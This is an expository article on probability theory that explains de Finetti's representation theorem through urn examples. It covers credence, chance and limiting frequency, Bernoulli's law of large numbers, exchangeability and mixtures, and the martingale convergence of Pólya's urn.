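# De Finetti's representation theorem and exchangeable sequences: why long-run frequency need not match the probability of a single trial

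## Credence, chance and relative frequency

De Finetti's representation theorem is a result in probability theory about repeated trials, such as tosses of one coin or draws from one urn. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti worked it out around 1930 and gave its best-known exposition in 1937. It concerns people who think the order of results makes no difference to their probability, so that white-white-black is as probable to them as black-white-white. Probability theorists call such beliefs exchangeable. From this condition alone, de Finetti derived what such people must believe about the long run and how those beliefs relate to the probability they give a single trial.

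Ordinary speech uses the word "probability" for several of the things that the theorem connects. A single urn is enough to pull them apart.

### Three numbers for one urn

Ruth puts seven white balls and three black ones into an urn. Tom knows only that every ball is white or black. He shakes the urn, draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back. After doing this ten times, he has seen white six times. Tom's credence that a draw would be white was 0.5 before he began. The chance of white on any draw is 0.7, if there are such things as chances, and its relative frequency so far is 0.6.

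Credence is a person's degree of belief, on a scale from 0 (certain that something is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). One way to measure it is to ask what price the person thinks is exactly right for a bet. Jeffrey (2004), in *Subjective Probability*, uses the hypothesis that there was once life on Mars. Someone who thinks one dollar is exactly right for a ticket that pays ten dollars if there was life, and nothing otherwise, has a credence of 0.1. Tom, who had no reason to favour either colour, would have thought 50 cents right for a ticket paying a dollar if the first ball was white. Ruth would have said 70 cents. They disagree, but neither has made a mistake, because they have different information.

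In *The subjective theory*, Gillies describes a version of the procedure that gives people a reason to answer honestly. The person names a price before the experimenter decides whether to buy or sell, so setting it too high or too low is a risk. De Finetti ran something like this with his students on Italian football results. He also invited the porter, who nearly always did best.

Prices of this sort must be consistent with one another. Suppose Tom would sell a ticket on white for 50 cents and a ticket on black for 40. Anyone could buy both for 90 cents and collect a dollar whatever came out. Bookmakers call a set of bets that loses in every case a "Dutch book", and a person's prices rule one out exactly when they obey the rules of probability. Gillies calls this the Ramsey–De Finetti theorem, after de Finetti and the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who arrived at the approach independently.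 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out, however, that people may bluff or have no exact price in mind, so it is safer to think of the price a person regards as fair, whether or not anyone bets. The rules also don't determine which probabilities Tom should start with, and 0.2 for white and 0.8 for black would satisfy them just as well.

Chance is an objective probability, which would belong to the urn and the way balls are drawn from it, whatever anyone believed. Gillies's examples are a carefully balanced die and an isotope of uranium, whose probability of disintegrating within a year looks as objective as its mass. Philosophers dispute whether chances exist. Ramsey allowed for objective probabilities alongside credences, but de Finetti did not. Those who accept chances usually hold that they should guide credence. David Lewis's Principal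 Principle, in simplified form, is that a person's credence in an outcome, on the supposition that its chance is x, should be x. If Ruth told Tom what she had put in the urn, his credence in white would move from 0.5 to 0.7. The principle does not apply when a person has inside information about the outcome. Once Tom has glimpsed the ball in his hand, for example, its chance of being white no longer matters to him.

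Relative frequency is the share of trials so far that came out white, and it can change with each draw. Some philosophers have wanted to identify probability with it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the difficulties with this view. A fair coin can land heads nine times in ten. A coin tossed only once has a relative frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, whatever its shape. And if probability were relative frequency, every coin tossed an odd number of times would count as biased.

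One response is to look instead at the limiting frequency, the value that the relative frequency approaches as the trials continue without end. This value may not exist. If one white is followed by two blacks, then four whites, then eight blacks, with each block twice as long as the one before, the relative frequency of white keeps moving between about one third and two thirds. A finite run of draws also doesn't determine the limit. If a million whites are followed only by blacks, the limiting frequency of white is 0.

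### Conditional probability, independence and expectation

The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the probability of A on the supposition that B is true. Provided B has a probability above 0,

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

A die lands on an odd number with probability 1/2 and on one with probability 1/6, so the probability of a one, given an odd number, is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3. This is the fair price of a ticket that pays a dollar if the die lands on one and is refunded if it lands on an even number. Conditional credences matter here because they fix in advance how a person will respond to evidence. Under the standard rule, which philosophers call conditioning, someone who learns B and nothing more takes their old credence in A given B as their new credence in A.

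Two events A and B are independent when supposing B does not change the probability of A, so that P(A | B) = P(A). The probability that both happen is then the product of their probabilities. Ruth knows what is in the urn, so as long as Tom keeps returning the balls, her credence in white on the second draw stays at 0.7 after a white on the first. Her credence in two whites is therefore 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

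If Tom kept the balls out, six of the remaining nine would be white after a first white, and her credence that the second ball is white would fall to 6/9, about 0.67. Yet before any draw, her credence that the second ball is white would still be 0.7, since it is as likely as the first to be any of the ten. So trials can all have the same probability without being independent. Trials are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) when they all have the same probability and no results carry any information about the others.

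An expectation is an average of possible values, each weighted by its probability. For Ruth, the expectation of a ticket that pays a dollar if the ball is white is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0, or 70 cents. Expectations add even if the trials are not independent, so the expected number of whites in ten draws is seven whether or not Tom returns the balls. If he returns them, the actual number could be anything from zero to ten, but if he keeps them out, it must be seven because ten draws empty the urn. An expectation alone therefore gives little information about how close the result will be to it. Sometimes the result cannot equal the expectation, as with a die, whose expected score is 3.5.

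### Bernoulli's law of large numbers

The classic theorem about how close the result will come is due to the Swiss mathematician Jacob Bernoulli, who died in 1705. Meyer (2005) quotes his remark that he had pondered the problem for twenty years. It runs as follows. Let the trials be i.i.d., with probability p of white on each, and let F be the relative frequency of white after n trials. Choose any margin ε above 0, however small. Then the probability that F differs from p by ε or more tends to 0 as n grows. A later and simpler argument puts a figure on it:

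P(F differs from p by ε or more) ≤ 1/(4nε²).

Each white scores 1 and each black scores 0. A score differs from p by 1 − p with probability p, and by p with probability 1 − p, so the expected squared difference is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). This quantity, the variance, is at most 1/4, which it reaches at p = 1/2.

Squaring the sum of the misses over n trials gives n squares, one for each trial, plus many products of the misses from two different trials. When the trials are independent, each of these products has expectation zero. With a fair coin, for example, the product is +1/4 if two tosses agree and −1/4 if they differ, and both cases are equally probable. The expectation of the squared sum is therefore that of the n squares alone, np(1 − p). Dividing by n², to pass from the number of whites to their share, gives p(1 − p)/n, which is at most 1/(4n).

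The last step is Chebyshev's inequality. If F differs from p by ε or more with probability q, those cases contribute at least qε² to the expected squared difference. That expectation is at most 1/(4n), so q is at most 1/(4nε²).

For 25,000 tosses of a fair coin and a margin of one percentage point, 4nε² is 4 × 25,000 × 0.0001 = 10, so the probability that heads make up 49% or less of the tosses, or 51% or more, is at most 1/10. In an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on polling, the lecturer applies the same bound to voters picked at random before a referendum. With 10,000 voters, the probability of missing the true "yes" share by more than a point is at most 25%, and 50,000 voters lower the bound to 5%. The lecturer adds that the inequality is not very accurate and that much smaller samples would do. For the 25,000 tosses, the actual probability is about 0.16%.

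The law of large numbers concerns the share of heads. The number of heads can move further and further from half the number of tosses even as the share approaches 1/2. In a million tosses of a fair coin, the probability of exactly half a million heads is less than one in a thousand. Under a stronger version of the law, which goes back to Émile Borel in 1909, the limiting frequency exists and equals p with probability 1. Even this is not a logical guarantee, since a fair coin could in principle land heads forever.

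The law of large numbers is a theorem, so it holds for any numbers that obey the rules of probability, including credences. Under Ruth's credences, the draws are i.i.d., each with probability 0.7 of being white. If Tom makes 25,000 draws, returning the ball each time, she should be at least 90% confident that the share of white will be within one percentage point of 70%.

### From one draw to many

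Before Tom began drawing, his credence in white was 1/2 for the first draw and also for the five-hundredth, since nothing he knew set one draw apart from another. His single-trial probability is this credence that a given trial will be white, before he has observed any. Tom might infer that, because this probability is 1/2, he should expect about half the draws to be white.

The inference is sound if "expect" refers only to a mathematical expectation. Expectations add up, so Tom's expected number of whites in a thousand draws is five hundred. But people who reason this way normally mean something stronger: that the share of white will probably be close to one half, as it would with a fair coin. That claim requires Bernoulli's law, which assumes independence.

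Suppose that Tom makes a thousand draws and 700 are white. If he had treated the draws as independent, he would still pay 50 cents for a ticket on the next one, as he would after a thousand whites in a row. Hardly anyone in his position would stick to that price. Jeffrey has a similar case with a thumbtack. Someone with no idea which way a tack tends to fall may reasonably give "point up" a credence of 1/2, and may well change that to 30% on learning that 20 tosses gave 6 ups. The tosses are not independent for this person, because the probability of an up is 0.5 without those results and 0.3 given them. Nor are the draws independent for someone who is unsure whether an urn is 90% white or only 10% white. In *Updating on Statistics*, a later chapter of the same book, Jeffrey (2004) calls statistical data "a prime determinant of subjective probabilities", which they could not be if people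 treated every trial as independent of the rest.

Tom puts the ball back and shakes the urn after each draw, so no draw influences the next, and in that sense the draws are independent. If there are chances, the chance of white is 0.7 every time, whatever came before. But Tom does not know that it is 0.7, so each ball he sees gives him some evidence about what Ruth put in, and therefore about the other draws. A white draw makes him more confident of further whites, so he considers two draws more likely to agree than to differ. Under his credences, the products in the derivation of the bound no longer have expectation zero, and the derivation fails.

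It is easy to assume without noticing that repeated trials are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). The textbook chapter *The Law of Large Numbers and Interpreting Probability* makes this assumption from the outset to link probability with long-run frequency. Dawid, in *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*, remarks that people typically make such an assumption automatically for coin tosses, and that de Finetti did not. Without it, Tom has a credence of 1/2 for each single draw and is ready to change his mind as the results come in, but he has no law of large numbers that would let him infer the long-run share of white from that credence. He needs another way to decide what to believe about that share.

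## Exchangeability: when the order of trials does not matter

Tom has no reason to think that his early draws differ from his later ones, so he considers white-white-black as probable as black-white-white, even though he does not treat the draws as independent. De Finetti built his theory on this indifference to order. It is a weaker assumption than i.i.d. draws, and Tom can make it while knowing almost nothing about the urn.

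### The definition

A person's credences over n trials are exchangeable if any two sequences of n results that differ only in order have the same probability. If the only possible results are white and black, two such sequences differ only in order when they contain the same number of whites. For an infinite series of trials, the credences are exchangeable if this condition holds for the first n trials, for every n.

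Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, define an infinite sequence as exchangeable if its probabilities stay the same under any reshuffling that moves only finitely many trials. This is equivalent to requiring, for every n, that reordering the first n trials leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the last trial that a reshuffling moves is the nth, it rearranges only the first n trials.

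The condition also applies to trials that are not next to each other. Tom's credence that draws 1 and 2 are both white must equal his credence that draws 3 and 8 are both white. Swapping the results in places 1 and 3, and those in places 2 and 8, turns each ten-draw sequence with white in places 1 and 2 into one with white in places 3 and 8. This produces every sequence of the second kind exactly once and leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the two totals are equal. The same argument with one swap shows that every draw has the same probability of being white.

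Exchangeability greatly reduces the number of probabilities that Tom has to settle. Ten draws can come out in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and without some such condition he would need a probability for each. With it he needs only 11, one for each possible number of whites from 0 to 10. The rest is division:

P(a given sequence with k whites) = P(k whites in n trials) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n trials are white. There are 210 ways to place six whites among ten draws. If Tom's credence in six whites is 0.105, each of those 210 sequences has a probability of 0.0005. He can choose the 11 numbers as he likes, provided that none is negative and they add up to 1.

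Exchangeability is a property of Tom's credences, not of the urn or the draws. Jeffrey calls it a "probabilistic state of mind". Suppose Ruth plans to replace the urn, after the fifth draw, with one that is 90% white. Her credence in black on the fifth draw and white on the sixth is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, while her credence in white followed by black is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, so the order matters to her. Tom does not suspect the switch, so his credences about the same draws can still be exchangeable, and he has made no mistake in reasoning.

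Fortini and Petrone make a similar point about an urn whose composition is fixed but unknown to the observer. The observer's exchangeable credences express a lack of information about that composition and do not describe the process that produces the draws.

### Three draws

With only three draws, Tom's credences are few enough to write out in full. Suppose that his credences in 0, 1, 2 and 3 whites are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Exchangeability then fixes the probability of all eight sequences, with W for white and B for black:

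| Number of whites | Credence in that number | Sequences | Probability of each sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | BBB | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | WBB, BWB, BBW | 1/15 (about 0.067) |
| 2 | 0.3 | WWB, WBW, BWW | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.4 | WWW | 0.4 |

The four sequences that begin with white are WWW, WWB, WBW and WBB. Their probabilities are 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 1/15, which add up to 2/3. The four sequences with white in second place are WWW, WWB, BWW and BWB. They have the same four probabilities, so the total is again 2/3. The probability of white on the third draw is also 2/3.

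A shorter calculation uses the expected number of whites, which is 0 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.4 = 2. This number is the sum of the three draws' probabilities of being white. Those probabilities are equal, so each is 2/3.

However, the single-trial probability does not determine the rest of a person's credences. Someone who is certain that exactly two of the three balls will be white, and has no view about the order, also has a credence of 2/3 in white on each draw. So does someone whose credence is 2/3 that all three will be white and 1/3 that none will. Both have exchangeable credences, but the first person is certain that the share of white will be 2/3, while the second is certain that it will not be.

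### Independence, equal probabilities and draws without replacement

If trials are i.i.d. under a person's credences, those credences are exchangeable. When Tom returns the balls, Ruth's credence in WWB is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, and her credence in BWW is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7. Both products equal 0.147, because the order of multiplication makes no difference. More generally, if each trial has probability p of being white, every sequence with k whites in n trials has probability

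pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

which depends only on how many whites there are. Equal probabilities are essential here. If Ruth replaces the urn halfway, she still treats the draws as independent, but her credences are not exchangeable.

The converse is false, as the three-draw example shows. If Tom regarded those draws as independent, his credence in three whites would be 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 8/27, or about 0.30, but it is 0.4. His credence that the first two draws are both white is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Given white on the first draw, his credence in white on the second is therefore 0.5 divided by 2/3, or 3/4, compared with 2/3 without that supposition.

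Equal single-trial probabilities are enough for exchangeability when there are only two trials, but not when there are more. With two trials, the probability of WB is the probability of white on the first trial minus the probability of WW, and the probability of BW is the probability of white on the second trial minus the probability of WW. So if white is equally probable on both trials, WB and BW are equally probable too.

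With three trials this no longer works. Suppose a machine releases white and black balls alternately, and Tom knows this but not which colour comes first. His credence is 1/2 in WBW and 1/2 in BWB, so each ball has a probability of 1/2 of being white. Yet WWB, which is a rearrangement of WBW, has probability 0. (The possibility of patterns like this one is part of why the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that rational credences are exchangeable in the absence of further information.)

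Draws without replacement are a less obvious case. Each ball that Tom keeps out changes what is left in the urn, so the draws do influence one another, and one might expect the order to matter. But Ruth's credence in WWB is now

7/10 × 6/9 × 3/8 = 126/720 = 0.175,

and her credence in BWW is

3/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 = 126/720 = 0.175.

The denominators are 10, 9 and 8 whatever colours are drawn. The numerators are 7 for the first white ball, 6 for the second and 3 for the first black, wherever those balls appear in the sequence. Reordering the colours only changes the order in which the numerators are multiplied, so the probability stays the same and Ruth's credences are exchangeable. Trials can therefore be exchangeable without being independent. The same is true of Pólya's urn, where each ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour.

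Ruth's draws without replacement are also negatively correlated, because a white on one draw lowers the probability of white on another from 7/10 to 6/9. In the three-draw example the correlation is positive, since a white raises the probability of another from 2/3 to 3/4. For i.i.d. trials the correlation is zero. All three are compatible with exchangeability over a limited number of trials, although Ruth's credences about the ten draws that empty the urn cannot be extended to an eleventh draw and remain exchangeable.

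### Averaging exchangeable credences

Now suppose Ruth tells Tom that seven of the balls are one colour and three are the other, but not which colour has seven. Tom returns each ball after drawing it. If he knew the majority colour, he would treat the draws as i.i.d., with a 0.7 probability of white if most balls were white and 0.3 if most were black. He gives each possibility a credence of 1/2, so his credence in any sequence of colours is the average of its probabilities under the two hypotheses. A weighted average of probability assignments is called a mixture.

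A mixture of exchangeable assignments is always exchangeable. To prove this, let P₁ and P₂ be two exchangeable assignments with weights w and 1 − w. For every sequence s, the mixture P gives

P(s) = wP₁(s) + (1 − w)P₂(s).

Let t be a rearrangement of s. Since P₁ and P₂ are exchangeable, P₁(t) = P₁(s) and P₂(t) = P₂(s). The weights are the same for every sequence, so the right-hand side has the same value for t as for s, and P(t) = P(s).

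The proof works for any finite number of assignments, and also for weights spread over a continuous range of assignments, with an integral in place of the sum. It does not require the trials to be independent under P₁ or P₂, so Tom could also average over urns from which he draws without replacement.

Independence, by contrast, can disappear in the averaging. Tom's credences for two draws after Ruth's hint are as follows:

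- WW: (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3)/2 = 0.29
- WB: (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7)/2 = 0.21
- BW: (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3)/2 = 0.21
- BB: (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7)/2 = 0.29

Each draw has a probability of 0.29 + 0.21 = 0.5 of being white, so WW would have a probability of 0.25 if the draws were independent. Given white on the first draw, Tom's credence in white on the second is 0.29/0.5 = 0.58. The draws are independent given either hypothesis, but a white ball is some evidence that white has the majority.

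Averaging i.i.d. assignments with different probabilities of white always makes the trials positively correlated. The probability of WW in the mixture is the average of the squares of those probabilities, while independence would require the square of their average. The average of the squares is larger, and the difference is the variance of the probabilities. Here 0.7 and 0.3 are both 0.2 away from their average of 0.5, so the variance is 0.2² = 0.04, which is the gap between 0.29 and 0.25.

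### De Finetti and "unknown probabilities"

De Finetti presented exchangeability in 1928, when he was 22, at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Bologna. He worked at Italy's central statistical institute in Rome and had never taken a course in probability. *De Finetti’s Contribution to Probability and Statistics* (Cifarelli and Regazzini, 1996) recounts that a biologist's paper on heredity had drawn him to the subject around 1925. *The subjective theory* reports that, by his own later account, he had also written a complete exposition of probability as degree of belief by April 1928.

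At least two people considered exchangeable trials before de Finetti. The Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson published a version of the condition in 1924. In the same year Jules Haag gave a talk in Toronto, printed in 1928, which Cifarelli and Regazzini credit with the definition and an incomplete proof of the representation theorem. De Finetti worked independently of Haag and supplied a rigorous proof. His fuller paper of 1930 was almost entirely mathematical. According to Galavotti (1991), in *The notion of subjective probability*, he connected the mathematics to his philosophy in lectures he gave in Paris in 1935. The lectures were published in 1937. He called such trials "equivalent", and the less ambiguous word "exchangeable" came later, from either George Pólya or Maurice Fréchet.

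Statisticians often say that a bent coin has a constant but unknown probability of landing heads, that the tosses are independent given this probability, and that we gradually learn its value from experience. De Finetti held that every probability is somebody's credence, so he had to ask what the unknown probability could be. It can't be a statistician's own credence in heads on the next toss, which isn't something one learns by tossing the coin. It can't be the coin's chance of landing heads either, if there are no chances. With an urn, the unknown quantity could be the proportion of white balls, but a bent coin contains no such proportion.

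Exchangeability let de Finetti describe the statistician's opinion without mentioning an unknown probability. The condition compares only observable sequences of results, such as heads-heads-tails and tails-heads-heads, so people can check whether their credences satisfy it without first deciding whether the coin has an objective chance of landing heads. De Finetti's representation theorem shows that this condition is strong enough to replace the statistician's description.

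Others, including the economist John Maynard Keynes in 1921, had already objected to "unknown probabilities". Zabell (1989) points out that a finite version of Pierre-Simon Laplace's classical analysis of repeated trials also avoids such objections. It replaces the unknown chance with the share of successes in a finite series. That share is a fact about the series, so a person can have credences about it just as they can about tomorrow's weather.

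De Finetti also wanted to explain why people rely on observed frequencies. Cifarelli and Regazzini describe how he divided the problem in two. The first part concerns only future trials. If Tom has seen some draws and considers white equally probable on each of the next hundred, that probability must equal the share of white he expects among them, because expectations add. The second, harder part asks when Tom may base this expectation on the share of white he has already seen. De Finetti answered that Tom may do so after many draws if his credences are exchangeable.

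## Urns whose long-run frequency can take several values

After Ruth's hint about the seven-to-three urn, Tom's credences were an average of two i.i.d. assignments. This kind of averaging can make his credence in white on each draw differ from every long-run frequency he thinks possible. The effect is easiest to see with a more lopsided urn, adapted from an exercise in Jeffrey's book.

### The two-composition urn

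Ruth fills a new urn with ten balls, nine of one colour and one of the other. She tells Tom this much, but not which colour has nine. The urn is therefore either 90% white or 10% white, and Tom, who has no reason to favour either composition, gives each a credence of 1/2. He will return every ball and shake the urn before drawing again. His credence that the first ball will be white is

1/2 × 0.9 + 1/2 × 0.1 = 0.5,

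and it is the same for every later draw.

If nine of the balls are white, the draws are i.i.d. with probability 0.9 of white, so the limiting frequency of white is 0.9 with probability 1. If only one is white, the limiting frequency is 0.1 with probability 1. Tom knows that the urn has one of these compositions, so he is certain that the relative frequency will converge. He has credence 1/2 that the limit will be 0.9, credence 1/2 that it will be 0.1, and credence 0 that it will be 0.5.

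The same holds for a finite series. In 10,000 draws, by the bound from the law of large numbers, the probability that the share of white differs from the proportion in the urn by more than five percentage points is at most 1/(4 × 10,000 × 0.05²) = 1/100, whichever composition the urn has. Tom should therefore be at least 99% confident that the share will be between 85% and 95% or between 5% and 15%. If he had treated the draws as independent, with probability 0.5 of white, he would have been at least 99% confident of a share between 45% and 55%.

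Tom's credence in drawing two whites in a row is (0.9² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.41, whereas it would be 0.25 if he treated the draws as independent. His credence in two blacks is also 0.41, so he is 82% confident that the first two balls will match. His credence in each of the two mixed sequences is 0.09.

With ten draws, the probability of exactly five whites is the same for both compositions, so no averaging is needed: 252 × 0.9⁵ × 0.1⁵, or about 0.0015. (There are 252 ways to place five whites among ten draws.) For independent draws at 0.5 it is 252/1,024, or about 0.246. The other numbers of whites compare as follows:

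| Whites in ten draws | Two-composition urn | Independent draws at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 10 | 0.349 | 0.002 |
| 1 or 9 | 0.387 | 0.020 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.194 | 0.088 |
| 3 or 7 | 0.057 | 0.234 |
| 4 or 6 | 0.011 | 0.410 |
| 5 | 0.0015 | 0.246 |

Five whites is the most probable result if the draws are independent, but Tom considers it the least probable. His credence in at most two whites or at least eight is about 0.93, compared with about 0.11 under independence.

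### Why an expected frequency of 0.5 does not predict a frequency near 0.5

Tom's expected share of white is 0.5 after any number of draws, but this is not a forecast of the share he will see. Suppose someone offers him two tickets on the share of white in 10,000 draws. The first pays that share of a dollar, so a share of 47% would pay 47 cents. Its fair price is 50 cents, although Tom is almost sure that it will pay about 90 cents or about 10. The second pays a dollar if the share is between 40% and 60%, and it is worth practically nothing to him.

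The forecast relies on the step in the derivation of the law of large numbers where the products of misses from different draws have expectation zero. For Tom, each product is +1/4 if the two balls match and −1/4 if they don't. Since he is 82% confident of a match, the expectation is 0.82 × 1/4 − 0.18 × 1/4 = 0.16. The squared sum over n draws contains n(n − 1) of these products, along with n squares of 1/4 each. Dividing by n² gives

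expected squared difference between the share and 0.5 = 0.16 + 0.09/n.

For independent draws with probability 0.5, the variance of the share after n draws is 0.25/n, which approaches zero as n grows. In Tom's case, the variance is 0.16 + 0.09/n, so it never falls below 0.16. That floor is the square of 0.4, the distance of both 0.9 and 0.1 from 0.5. The term 0.09/n comes from the scatter of the results around the proportion in the urn. As the number of draws grows, this term becomes negligible and the share settles near 0.9 or 0.1, depending on the urn's composition.

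If Tom has to guess the share in advance, his best guess depends on how it is scored. If he must pay a fine proportional to the square of his error, he should say 0.5, even though he knows he will miss by about 0.4. If he wins a prize only for coming within 0.05 of the share, he should say 0.9 or 0.1, since a guess of 0.5 is almost certain to lose.

The share of white balls does tend to 0.5 if each draw comes from a new urn and a fair coin decides each urn's majority colour. Suppose Ruth prepares 10,000 urns this way, giving nine balls to the colour the coin picks, and Tom draws one ball from each. The draws are independent, and the number of whites will probably be within a hundred of 5,000. If he makes all 10,000 draws from one urn, the number will probably be within a hundred of 9,000 or of 1,000. The expected number is 5,000 in both cases. The coin tosses matter because, if Tom's credence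 of 1/2 came only from his ignorance of Ruth's habits, she might, for all he knows, have given white the majority in every urn. He could not then be confident of a share near 0.5, even with a new urn for each draw.

### The chance of white and the single-trial probability

This is consistent with the law of large numbers. Given the urn's composition, the frequency of white tends to the chance of drawing white, assuming there are chances. Someone who rejects chances can say instead that the frequency tends to the proportion of white balls in the urn.

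The long-run frequency need not match Tom's single-trial probability of white. His 0.5 is the average of the two possible limits, weighted by his credence in each, and an average of two different numbers can't equal either of them unless all the weight is on one. Ruth knows which colour has nine balls, so her single-trial probability equals the limit she expects.

The weights do not have to be equal. Suppose Tom has heard that Ruth likes white, so he is 75% confident that nine of the balls are white. His single-trial probability is now 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. Ruth had the same credence in white for her first urn, which held seven white balls and three black ones. But she was certain that the frequency would tend to 0.7, while Tom is certain that it will tend to either 0.9 or 0.1.

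*The Laplace-Jaynes approach to induction* (Porta Mana, Månsson and Björk, 2007) quotes a passage in which the physicist E. T. Jaynes described a similar contrast. Someone who has examined a penny and found it fair gives heads a probability of 1/2, and might give the same probability to the hypothesis that there was once life on Mars. Jaynes called these the same "external" probabilities with very different "internal" states of knowledge, because one more fact about Mars could completely change the probability of past life there, while five tails in a row would leave the probability of heads at 1/2.

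Life on Mars is not a repeatable trial, so it has no long-run frequency to compare with the penny's. Porta Mana and colleagues add a repeatable example, a trickster's coin that lands either heads every time or tails every time. Someone who doesn't know which kind of coin it is has a credence of 1/2 in heads on the first toss, as with the honest penny. But the limiting frequency of heads is either 1 or 0, and a single toss would reveal it. This is an extreme version of the two-composition urn, with 100% and 0% in place of 90% and 10%.

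### An urn of N balls

Ruth now fills an urn with N balls and tells Tom how many there are but nothing about their colours. There could be any number of white balls from 0 to N. If there are k, and Tom returns each ball after drawing it, the frequency of white tends to k/N. The possible limits are therefore 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. Writing w₀, w₁, …, w_N for Tom's credences in the different numbers of white balls, his single-trial probability is

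w₀ × 0 + w₁ × 1/N + w₂ × 2/N + … + w_N × 1,

which is again the average of the possible limits.

If N = 3 and Tom has a credence of 1/4 in each composition, his single-trial probability is (0 + 1/3 + 2/3 + 1)/4 = 1/2. The long-run frequency can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, but not 1/2, because three balls cannot be half white. Tom can therefore know before the first draw that the frequency will not settle at his probability for that draw.

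Whenever Tom gives equal credence to all the compositions, his single-trial probability of white is 1/2, because for every composition with k white balls there is one with k black balls. The limit can be 1/2 only if N is even, and it may still be improbable. Tom's credence in it is 1/11 for ten balls and 1/101 for a hundred. With a hundred balls, the limit is within five percentage points of 1/2 if from 45 to 55 are white. That covers 11 of the 101 compositions, so Tom is about 89% confident that the long-run share of white will differ from his single-trial probability by more than five points.

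Tom could also reasonably have unequal credences in the compositions. If Ruth tells him that she tossed a fair coin for each of the hundred balls to decide its colour, his single-trial probability is still 1/2 and the possible limits are the same 101 values, but most of his credence is now on compositions near half and half. He is about 73% confident that the limit will be within five percentage points of 1/2, up from 11% with equal credences. To say how close the frequency is likely to come to 1/2, Tom needs his credences in all the compositions, not just his probability for a single draw.

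### Pólya's urn

In every urn so far, Ruth fixed the composition before the first draw, and Tom was unsure of the limiting frequency only because he was unsure of the composition. Pólya's urn, by contrast, starts with one white ball and one black ball, and Tom knows this. He draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this without end. According to Pemantle's *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (2007), Pólya introduced the urn to model the spread of infectious disease, among other things. Drawing a colour makes that colour more probable on the next draw, much as each case of a disease can lead to more cases.

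The chance of white changes at every draw. It starts at 1/2. After a white, two of the three balls are white, so it rises to 2/3. After a black it falls to 1/3. In general, if k of the first n draws were white, the urn contains k + 1 white balls out of n + 2, and the chance of white on the next draw is

(k + 1)/(n + 2).

One might expect the order of results to matter a great deal in an urn like this, because early draws affect everything that follows. In fact Tom's credences are exchangeable. Two whites and a black can come out in three orders:

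- WWB: 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12
- WBW: 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12
- BWW: 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12

As with draws without replacement, a new order only rearranges the numerators. Here they are 1, 2, 3 and so on for successive whites, and the same for successive blacks, while the denominators are 2, 3, 4 and so on. Any sequence with k whites in n draws therefore has probability

k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!,

where k! stands for 1 × 2 × … × k, and 0! counts as 1. Since the credences are exchangeable, every draw has the same single-trial probability of white, which must be the 1/2 of the first draw. For the second draw, for instance, it is 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/2.

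There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) sequences of n draws with k whites. Multiplying this by the probability of each sequence gives 1/(n + 1) for every k, so all numbers of whites from 0 to n are equally probable. In ten draws, the probability of exactly five whites is 1/11, or about 0.09, and the probability of at most two or at least eight is 6/11, or about 0.55. Both probabilities lie between their values for independent draws and for the two-composition urn. As n grows, the probability that the share of whites falls between any two values, such as 0.2 and 0.5, approaches the difference between them, here 0.3.

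### Why the frequency settles in Pólya's urn

Every number of whites is equally likely, but this does not show that the share of whites settles in any one run, since it could keep moving between 0 and 1. The Cambridge lecture notes *Introduction to Martingales* include a plot of 200 simulated runs of 1,000 steps each. Each run appears to level off, and the levels are spread over the whole range.

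The proportion of white balls settles partly because each new ball has less effect as the urn fills. The first draw moves the proportion from 1/2 to 2/3 or 1/3, but once the urn holds a hundred balls, no draw can move it by as much as one percentage point. Shrinking steps alone don't guarantee that a proportion settles, however. In the series with ever-longer blocks of white and black, each result also moves the relative frequency less and less, yet it never settles.

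Such swings are ruled out because the proportion of white balls in Pólya's urn has no tendency to rise or fall. Suppose three of the four balls are white. After the next draw, the proportion becomes 4/5 with probability 3/4 and 3/5 with probability 1/4, so its expected value is 3/4 × 4/5 + 1/4 × 3/5 = 3/4, the same as before the draw. This holds for any other composition too. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale.

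The proof in the notes can be put in terms of trading. Suppose Tom can buy and sell a share in the urn, priced in dollars at the current proportion of white balls. He buys whenever the price drops below 40 cents and sells when it next rises above 60. Each completed trade earns him more than 20 cents. If he stops while holding a share, he loses less than 40 cents on it. But the price has no tendency to rise or fall, so no trading rule has a positive expected profit. The expected number of completed trades therefore cannot exceed two, however long he continues, because otherwise his expected gains would exceed his largest possible loss.

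If the expected number of such climbs is at most two, the probability of infinitely many is 0. The same argument works for any other pair of prices, so with probability 1 the proportion does not oscillate forever and therefore converges. The relative frequency of white draws, k/n, converges to the same limit, because it differs from the proportion, (k + 1)/(n + 2), by at most 1/(n + 2). In the earlier urns the frequency tended to a fixed chance, but in Pólya's urn the chance changes from draw to draw, and the frequency and the chance approach a common limit.

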